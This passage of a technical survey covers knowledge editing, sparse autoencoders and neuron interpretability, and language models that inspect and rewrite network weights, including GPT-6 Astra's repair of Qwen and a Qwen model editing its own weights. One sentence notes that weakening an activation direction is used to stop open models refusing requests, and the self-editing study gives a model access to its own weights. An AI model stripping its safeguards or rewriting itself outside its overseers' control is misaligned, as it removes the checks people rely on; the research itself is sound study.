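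*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did better by following the edits with a second round of training that rewards the model for complete answers that use the new fact. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on a revised version of the test, by the number of facts in the chain. The correct answers are the old ones for the unedited model and the new ones for the edited models.

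| Model | Edited fact alone | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | not applicable | 69.1 | 36.2 | 85.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |

EtCon's shortfall is partly due to the model recalling only 54.1% of the edits, and probably also to where in the network the edits sit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found that models look up a fact in earlier layers when the question names its subject, and in deeper layers when they have to work out the subject first. If an engineer edits a fact about "Northfield" in an early layer, the model may therefore miss the edit when asked about "the company that makes this pump".

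Edits can also affect each other's consequences. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in a widely used set of 3,000 test items from MQuAKE, edits belonging to other items made 998 of the supposedly correct answers wrong. Each answer was right if a model received only that item's edits, but not if one store held the edits for every item. MQuAKE's designers have since corrected the set. Experts who share a store could run into the same problem when one person's correction changes what follows from another's.

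### Whether a correct outcome exists

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing has no defined correct outcome. They list twelve open problems, several of which appear in the Northfield table.

One difficulty in deciding what else to change is that a new fact could be true in several ways. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. A bare edit request also doesn't show who made it or on what evidence, and a public chatbot should resist some of its users' claims. Many consequences are only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. The right response also depends on what the model believed before, which is hard to establish. And if a model simulates many different authors instead of holding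 one set of beliefs, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

These points explain why some rows of the table are undetermined, but other rows are determined. Anyone who accepts that Osei alone runs Northfield must also accept that Osei runs the company that makes Northfield's pumps. RippleEdits mostly tests strict consequences like this one. Editing methods do badly on them, and their poor results can't be blamed on the lack of a complete standard.

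Hase and colleagues also showed that probable consequences can have a definite answer in an artificial world. They generated a text of 204 million tokens about people and things whose properties depended on each other in known ways. A person's occupation, for example, depended on where they had studied. They trained a small language model on this text and gave the same data to a Bayesian model, which calculates what a rational agent should believe. Its probability for an occupation $o_d$ adds up the possibilities for the school $o_u$:

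$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s)$$

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that a person attended a school where 60% of students become politicians, and 5% likely that they attended one where 10% do. The probability that the person is a politician should then be $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or 57.5%.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights, and it learned the requested facts every time. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. This is strong evidence against that editing method on that model. The model had just 83 million weights, though, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

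The Bayesian standard also does not represent time. It treats an edit as a large number of new observations, so it cannot distinguish a chief executive who has left from one who never held the post. Someone has to specify which is true, and the person making the edit usually knows.

### Finding the consequences in a readable store

An expert can add the missing date and reason to a plain-text store, but the store doesn't automatically find the other facts that must change. Correcting Northfield's entry leaves Berg's name in every other entry that mentions the company's leadership.

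One solution is to work out an edit's consequences only when someone asks about them. MeLLo, a system introduced with MQuAKE, stores edits as sentences outside the model. It splits a question into smaller ones and checks each provisional answer against the stored sentences. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a system that also keeps edits as text. A classifier picks out the edits relevant to a question, and the system makes the model less likely to begin its answer with the old fact. On facts from RippleEdits, this method gave the new answer to 98.5% of direct questions and left 99.8% of unrelated answers unchanged. AlphaEdit did equally well on the direct questions but preserved only 28.6% of the unrelated answers. Methods that store edits as text avoid the damage caused by repeated weight edits, but an outdated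 summary elsewhere in the store can still mislead the model or a human reader.

The alternative is to update the other entries when the expert makes the edit. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*, built a system called RAID to do this at the engineering company Bosch. Its store explains the names of semiconductor tests, which engineers assemble from short codes. A language model drafts the explanations and experts correct them. In one example, an expert changes "cross-reference register" to "cross routing register" in the description of a single test. RAID then takes three steps:

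1. A language model compares the old and new wording to infer what the expert meant. The edit may correct a wrong meaning, make a vague one more precise, or only tidy the language. Here the model infers that the code XREG has the wrong definition, and proposes a new one.
2. Once the expert approves the definition, RAID shows the search it will use to find other tests that contain XREG. The expert can change the search before running it.
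3. RAID drafts new descriptions for the tests it finds, and the expert accepts, rejects or edits them.

The store's list of which codes occur in which names works much like Doyle's justifications, since it records what depends on each definition.

Guo and colleagues tested RAID on a public list of drug names, whose parts include ingredients and dose forms. A language model put errors into 240 descriptions of ingredients, and the researchers gave RAID the corrections as if an expert had made them. RAID classified 239 of the 240 edits correctly. For the 159 edits that led to a search, it found all 2,744 drug entries that needed attention.

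It also wrongly found 139 entries, all because one ingredient's name occurs inside another's. For example, a correction to tretinoin also brought up isotretinoin, a different drug. RAID then rewrote 115 correct descriptions. In a hospital's store, this kind of error could attach one drug's description to another.

The perfect score for finding entries applies only to consequences that can be inferred from the names. In the user study, four experienced semiconductor engineers tried RAID on Bosch's own data and pointed out links it had missed. After a correction to the code GLS1, some expected RAID to also consider GLS2 and GLS3. Others mentioned tests that engineers use in pairs or that share a physical setting, which the store doesn't record. The engineers rated RAID's guesses about their intentions 4 out of 5, but wanted a clearer view of how far a change would reach before they applied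 it. They also found it slow to review proposals one at a time, even when the proposals were right. The study didn't compare RAID with editing by hand, so it doesn't show how much work RAID saves.

### Whether the expert should approve every consequence

In the drug test, each edit that led to a search affected about 17 entries. If an expert spent half a minute on each entry, 159 edits would take about 23 hours. Hase and colleagues similarly argue that agents shouldn't spend all their effort keeping their beliefs coherent.

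Relying on software alone to list the related facts is also risky. Huang and colleagues checked the lists that their own system had generated for 200 edits from RippleEdits. They found a mistake or a conflict in 7.5% of the lists, and in 13% of the lists for another standard set of questions. They looked at only a few facts per list and did not check for missing facts, so the true rates are probably higher.

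RAID's errors suggest a quicker way to review its edits. All 139 wrongly selected entries came from six of the 159 edits, an average of 23 each. A pharmacist who glanced at the names returned by each search would probably notice isotretinoin among the tretinoin products, without reading any of the new descriptions. But this check can't reveal consequences that the search missed.

It therefore seems reasonable that the expert should always confirm what the edit means, including its date and whether it replaces a fact or corrects a mistake. Software could then apply the consequences that follow from a recorded rule, log them so that people can undo them, and show the expert a sample. Consequences that no rule determines need a person, who may not know the answer either. For example, the expert who enters Osei's appointment may not know who now runs Calder Valves. The store should then mark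 the entry for the head of Calder Valves as unconfirmed, so that the model doesn't keep naming Osei or guess at a successor.

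## Whether people can read a trained network's features and neurons

Knowledge editing takes a statement that a doctor can read and changes the network's weights to match it, but nobody can read the changed weights. If an ordinary network already contained readable parts, the doctor could instead find the part behind a wrong answer and adjust it. Researchers have looked for readable parts among neurons and features. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward network, and its activation is one number at each position in the text. A feature is a direction in the space of activations and may involve thousands of neurons.

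### Why one neuron can respond to both cats and cars

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to unrelated things. The label "cat" would be wrong for this neuron, and switching it off to stop the network from recognising cats might also affect how the network handles cars.

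The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds two details to this definition: the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and their directions are nearly at right angles. An invented network with two neurons could store three features like this:

$$\text{cat} = (0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad \text{lamp} = (0,\ -1)$$

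The second neuron has the value 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so it looks polysemantic. A later layer can tell the two apart by taking the dot product of the activations with each feature's direction. A picture of a cat scores 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for both "car" and "lamp", and the layer can ignore negative scores. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add to (0, 1), and "cat" and "car" each score only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can fit many more directions than neurons, with much less overlap than in this example.

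A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. The network could instead store its features at exact right angles but along directions that don't line up with single neurons, represent them non-linearly, or build its representations without separate features at all.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If superposition is the right explanation, the features should be recoverable even though single neurons are hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover them from the first network's activations, $x$. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, its encoder computes a longer list of numbers, $f$. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

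$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function $g$ usually turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$ here, is its direction. In the classic version, training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

with every $d_i$ kept at length 1. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

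This loss doesn't always favour the features the network uses. Suppose cats and cars often appear together in the pictures above. The SAE could describe (0, 1) as a cat at strength 1 plus a car at strength 1, which adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. It could also learn a single "cat with car" feature in the direction (0, 1), which rebuilds the activations equally well and adds only $\lambda$. Training would favour the combined feature even if the network treats cats and cars separately. Arora and colleagues list other known faults, including features that split into several narrower ones and a leftover error that nobody can interpret.

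A feature has no name at first, so researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the description, they have a second model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, then compare the predictions with its actual activity.

To steer the model with a feature, software replaces its strength $f_i$ with a chosen value $c$ while the model is running:

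$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $c$ to zero removes the feature's contribution, and a high value exaggerates it. An operator can undo the change immediately, as in Steerling-8B.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can change the model's output, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths.

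The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq wrote that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### A name, a faithful name and a working control

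Discussions of readable features often confuse three claims. The weakest is that a feature or neuron can be named, because a language model will write a description for almost any set of passages. A stronger claim is that the name is faithful, meaning that someone who knows only the name can predict when the feature or neuron will be active. The third claim is that changing it does what its name suggests. This may not hold even when the name is faithful, because what activates a feature or neuron may differ from what it adds to the output.

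A description of when a neuron activates may not reveal how the neuron affects a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama 3.1 model that promotes the word "John" in answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so an operator who relied on it would not expect switching off the neuron to affect either answer.

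AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and others, tests detection and steering separately on two Gemma 2 models. It took its concepts from the names of SAE features, which should have helped the SAEs. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above one without it. SAE features averaged about 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. A much simpler method averaged about 0.94. Its direction is the average activations for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. For steering, SAE features averaged about 0.17 out of 2, while describing the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89.

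Part of the poor steering score came from how researchers chose the features. In another 2025 paper, Dana Arad and colleagues found that the features that respond to a concept often differ from those that make a model write about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering scores doubled or tripled, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labels.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAE features in March 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained on labelled examples, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. A probe limited to one SAE feature fit even the training examples poorly. A probe with about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar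 requests.

These comparisons mostly concern concepts that someone already knows how to ask for. An SAE can also find features that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do. Even so, the results affected research priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues explained that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted, towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Lindsey attributes that shift mainly to an urgent need to monitor and investigate current models, so it is not a judgment on SAEs.

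### Training a network to have small circuits

Networks can also be trained to be readable, as Steerling-8B was with its named concepts. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are fewer paths to follow. For each simple programming task they tested, the researchers removed every part the model could do without, leaving what is called a circuit. Circuits from these weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

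One circuit closes quoted text in Python with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. A programmer can follow every step and predict what would happen if one were missing.

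The researchers estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Cammarata's case that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped publish some of that evidence while at OpenAI. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

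A neuron once thought to detect cats and cars has been reinterpreted as a detector of V shapes. Gao Yunyi (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), explains how the earlier reading may have gone wrong. Researchers used to study a neuron by generating the image that activated it most. The training pictures contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to how real pictures activate the network, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The spray is the most telling example because it is unrelated to cats or cars.

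Cammarata also revisits a circuit that Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020, in which a car signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata now interprets these neurons as detecting whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which can be true of both dogs and cars. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car from this particular combination of neurons, and Cammarata found none that did.

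Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After the architecture was changed, with the same training data and model size, Cammarata judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed largely interpretable, though the smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

A harsher test cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition is at work, a network with so little space should combine unrelated things. Gao Yunyi describes one neuron that instead combined ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others that covered round shapes. This counts against superposition in this layer, but the layer comes early in the network and deals mostly with shapes, which are easier to merge into sensible groups than facts about people or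 drugs.

For language models, the essay gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using older tools and an older model.

The 90% estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", adding neighbouring meanings over time. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The chain makes sense afterwards, but a person who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". With enough imagination, a reader can connect almost any two words in this way. The estimates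 therefore need tests in which someone predicts a neuron's behaviour from its description before checking the neuron.

### Tests on language-model neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran such tests in November 2026 (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. AI agents studied individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, which is easier than telling apart two closely related passages.

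Tigges and colleagues also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. It is better evidence that a description is faithful, because the model had to use the predicted values. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. However, some neurons were truly polysemantic, and the descriptions worked best for strong activations.

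Weak activations seem to matter less. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Arora and colleagues had already found that small groups of neurons can control particular behaviours. They studied how a Llama 3.1 model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are", and scored a circuit $C$ by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

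Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the right verb, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average value. For $m(C)$, only the neurons outside the circuit $C$ are fixed. A circuit scores 1 if it preserves the whole preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, which matched the best SAE features. Neurons looked worse in earlier studies partly because those studies measured a layer's outputs instead of the activations inside it, which made circuits about 100 times larger.

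Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of a given city's state. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

Neurons also compare fairly well with trained tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons in open-weight models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They based this figure on what neurons add to the output, so a neuron that activates on many unrelated inputs could still count as contributing a single concept.

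### What Cammarata's critics dispute

Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives people outside the field an unrealistic picture of it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was less critical, and found the work interesting but not a significant update. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports all three comments. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far.

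Tigges and colleagues published their tests three weeks after that article, and the results partly answer Potts's criticism that the idea was a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because a person could name every neuron and still not understand how thousands of them together produce an output.

The number of neurons involved supports Hilton. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. For a single token in the largest model, a person would need 79 hours to read the descriptions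 of the needed neurons at one second each. Specific behaviours need far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verbs, but somebody has to pick out the behaviour first.

Superposition may also remain in the connections between neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little of it in the neurons themselves but some in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. It would then be hard to tell how even perfect features connect. In the two-neuron example, "cat" and "lamp" have a dot product of −0.5, so a connection appears between them although they are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights and warn that a large one can make two parts look functionally connected when they never interact in practice.

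All this limits what a doctor could correct. Neurons are learned and the model uses them, so a faithful description of one would come close to meeting the conditions for a shared store. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent related concepts. The doctor might read a dozen neurons about statins, enzymes and antibiotics without finding one that holds the false claim that clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin.

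### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach trains a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. LatentQA, from 2024, gives this second model all the activations at a chosen layer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, send them through a narrow channel instead, so that people can see what the answers are based on. An encoder reads the activations $a$ of a Llama 3.1 model, scores 32,768 concepts at each token and keeps the 16 highest scores:

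$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder, an adapted copy of the same Llama model, receives only $a'$ and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions.

The first stage of training needs no human labels. The researchers split web text into sets of three consecutive 16-token pieces. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses Llama's activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

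Huang and colleagues check the answers against Llama's behaviour. They use only conversations in which Llama's replies to several questions consistently fit one assumption about the user. The decoder trained on 78 kinds of assumption and was tested on two others, gender and age. The decoder did about as well as LatentQA once the encoder had trained on at least 36 million tokens, but it did poorly with an ordinary SAE as the encoder.

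This check is stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, but it tests the decoder's answer, not the descriptions of the concepts behind it. Those descriptions come from the same automatic process as the descriptions of SAE features. In one test, the user asked about hormones in a conversation that mentioned the user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions". The descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These concepts may well represent something male, but a person who read only the descriptions would not expect them to be active in this conversation.

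A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the information. When Llama refuses a harmful request, its stated reason is usually to protect the user, while the decoder's explanation is legal liability. Liability concepts are indeed active at that point. To find out whether they cause the refusal, someone would have to suppress them and see whether Llama still refuses.

Before trusting a model's answer about a patient on simvastatin, a doctor could ask a decoder like this what the model had assumed about the patient, and might learn that it had assumed the patient was young and healthy. But the doctor could not correct that assumption by rewriting the decoder's sentence, because the model never reads it.

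## Language models that inspect and rewrite a network's weights

A language model that writes code can both describe a network's state and change it, whereas a decoder like this can only describe it. The doctor could tell the language model in ordinary words that a network calls a dangerous drug combination safe, and the language model could search the weights for the cause and change them. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Rikiya Takehi, a researcher at MIT, expects models to treat weights "like readable, editable code". The doctor still couldn't read the weights and would rely on a model to read them.

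The doctor would then have to judge the language model's edit. TEIRESIAS was a similar intermediary between MYCIN and its experts, but it could show them each new rule in English. Nothing translates a change in a network's weights into English as directly. The language model can summarize its edit, but the summary may omit or misdescribe part of what changed.

### Raw numbers, Python and test runs

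In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra interpret, repair or write networks by working directly with their weights. Astra had to do this without gradients, the calculations used in ordinary training to determine which way to move each weight. They call this weight-space programming and describe Astra's abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms".

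Astra's tools varied widely between experiments. Sometimes it received only the weights, as plain numbers. For larger networks it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and in some cases it could also run the network. The table draws on two critical reviews, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026).

| Task | Weights in the network | Astra's tools | Result |
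|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | None, but one recorded failure to study | From 0 successes in 256 tries to 1,024 in 1,024 |
| Name the language a small text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 right |
| Pick out a version of Gemma 3 that flatters users | 270 million | Python | Failed |
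| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python and limited test runs | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve Gemma 3 at maths | 270 million | Python and test runs | From 6.8% to at most 7.7% |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | About 870 million | Python and test runs | From 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, but that meant turning its own strategies into weights, not interpreting weights that came from training.

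Honnibal's main objection is that the post's summary does not distinguish between these techniques. Astra worked from raw numbers alone only on networks with at most 172,000 weights, and it used Python for every real language model. A reader who learns that Astra can identify a network "just by looking at the raw weights" may wrongly assume that it fixed Qwen the same way.

The small networks were also easier to interpret than they might seem. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each input of the game networks corresponded to one square of the board and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke thinks a person could recognise at least three of the four games from a heat map of the first layer's weights, which takes three lines of Python to make. Maier adds that the last layer of the image generators is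 close to a picture of the shape. Even so, Astra drew outlines, while the generators produce filled shapes.

Two of the smaller results are more convincing. In the three text models, Astra identified every attention head that copies earlier text, with no false positives, although it used a method that human researchers had already published. In the car repair, the edit took the controller from never succeeding to never failing, but this was a single edit to a single controller.

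### The repair of a model that repeated itself

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model from Alibaba with a "thinking" mode that writes out long reasoning before answering. In this mode, the model often repeats itself until it reaches its output limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at maths, and let it run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. According to Goedecke, Astra wrote four pairs of texts, one looping and one not, and measured which weights contributed to the difference. It traced the repetition to a single direction, $u$, that the feed-forward networks in layers 15 and 19 write into the model's activations. It then changed the output weights, $W$, of 64 neurons in each layer. The post puts the total at 0.016% of the model's weights. Syed (2026),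 in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out the formula from the released files:

$$W' = W - 6\,u\,u^{\top}W$$

Since $u$ has length 1, the amount that these neurons write along $u$ becomes

$$u^{\top}W' = u^{\top}W - 6\,u^{\top}W = -5\,u^{\top}W$$

If the neurons wrote 2 units along $u$ before the edit, removing the direction would leave 0, but this edit leaves −10. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes the change as a subtraction after which the layers could no longer write the pattern, and other accounts also call it a removal. That description is wrong about the edited neurons, though it is closer to the truth for the model as a whole. On looping text, Syed found that the cosine between the model's running total and $u$ fell from 0.21 to 0.07 at layer 15, presumably because the reversed signal offsets what other parts of the network write.

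The search took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, of which Astra spent 4.7 waiting for a service outage to end. Franzen gives the scores before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, primary-school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

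With only 10 or 25 batches of test runs, Astra did not stop the loops, and the MATH-500 score reached just 12.3% and 14.1%, respectively. Maier notes that Astra made only one attempt at each budget, so nobody knows how reliably it would find the repair again.

### How much of the gain was mathematics

Qwen's makers warn that thinking mode is prone to loops in this model and leave it off by default. Carlos Toledo, an outside researcher, ran the unedited model with thinking off and got 44% on MATH-500, as Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports. Another outsider, Jonathan Coletti, tested both versions in both modes, with results that Novaknown reproduces:

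| MATH-500 | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited model | 50.2% | 43.6% |

Most of the sixfold gain therefore depends on the choice of baseline. The edited model beats the best unedited setting by about 4 points, but if thinking is left off, its answers are slightly worse than before the edit.

In reply, Takehi and colleagues defend thinking mode as "a reasonable setting where the model loops" and note that switching it off leaves the faulty weights unchanged. This is a fair defence of the claim that Astra repaired a fault, but not of the claim that it improved the model's mathematics, which they disclaim later in the post. Gemma 3, which rarely loops, barely improved.

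Goedecke and Honnibal also argue that a competent engineer could have made the same repair. It is standard to compare activations on two sets of texts and weaken the direction that separates them, and people already do this to stop open models from refusing requests. Goedecke later called the work impressive, but expects language models to speed up AI research by improving training, not by adjusting weights directly.

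Maier wanted a comparison with methods that need less compute, and Syed supplied one later that month. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%, while Astra's edit raised it to about 19%. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's best result was 46.7%. A combination of the two scored 62.2%, so Astra's edit added something that this kind of training did not.

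Syed also trained 139,750 weights at random positions, slightly more than Astra changed, and the model scored 43.4% at the shorter limit. For this fault, training almost any set of weights of that size would be enough, so an edit to only 0.016% of the weights is not necessarily precise.

The repair still stands despite these criticisms, since Coletti and Syed both reproduced it from the released files. Astra found a real fault in a language model and wrote a change that fixes it, without training. The evidence does not show that Astra can understand a language model from raw numbers, or that it does anything here that people cannot.

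### A model that edits itself

Astra is far more capable than the model it repaired. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could repair itself. They gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice maths problems, a Python session with access to its own weights, and 20 chances to run itself. The software blocked gradient computation. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it once on reserved problems, and the model could then withdraw it.

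The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems was 57.2% with the original weights, 61.3% with the edit from the second session, and 63.8% with the edit from the eighth. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-5}$), even allowing for eight attempts. Each session started from the original weights, so a better edit replaced a worse one and the gains did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues nevertheless present this as a model whose accuracy only rises from session to session.

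The best edit was also very simple. It added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer that uses linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens, as with the smaller Qwen model. In one example, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

### The damaged copy and the effect of size

For a second test, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved nothing. The undamaged model did the repairs and was told only that some values were corrupt.

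The language model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The language model capped every weight above 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others. The network's accuracy on unseen problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The repaired network also recovered 83% of the original accuracy on six sets of image tasks, although the language model had worked only with text.

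The damage was unusually easy to find. In an earlier check, noise less than a third as strong barely changed accuracy, so the researchers had to use values so extreme that comparing sizes is enough to find them. The repair also changed more than it needed to. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had lowered it by 22 points.

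Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks:

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing after its edits, then withdrew them | 0% before and after |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
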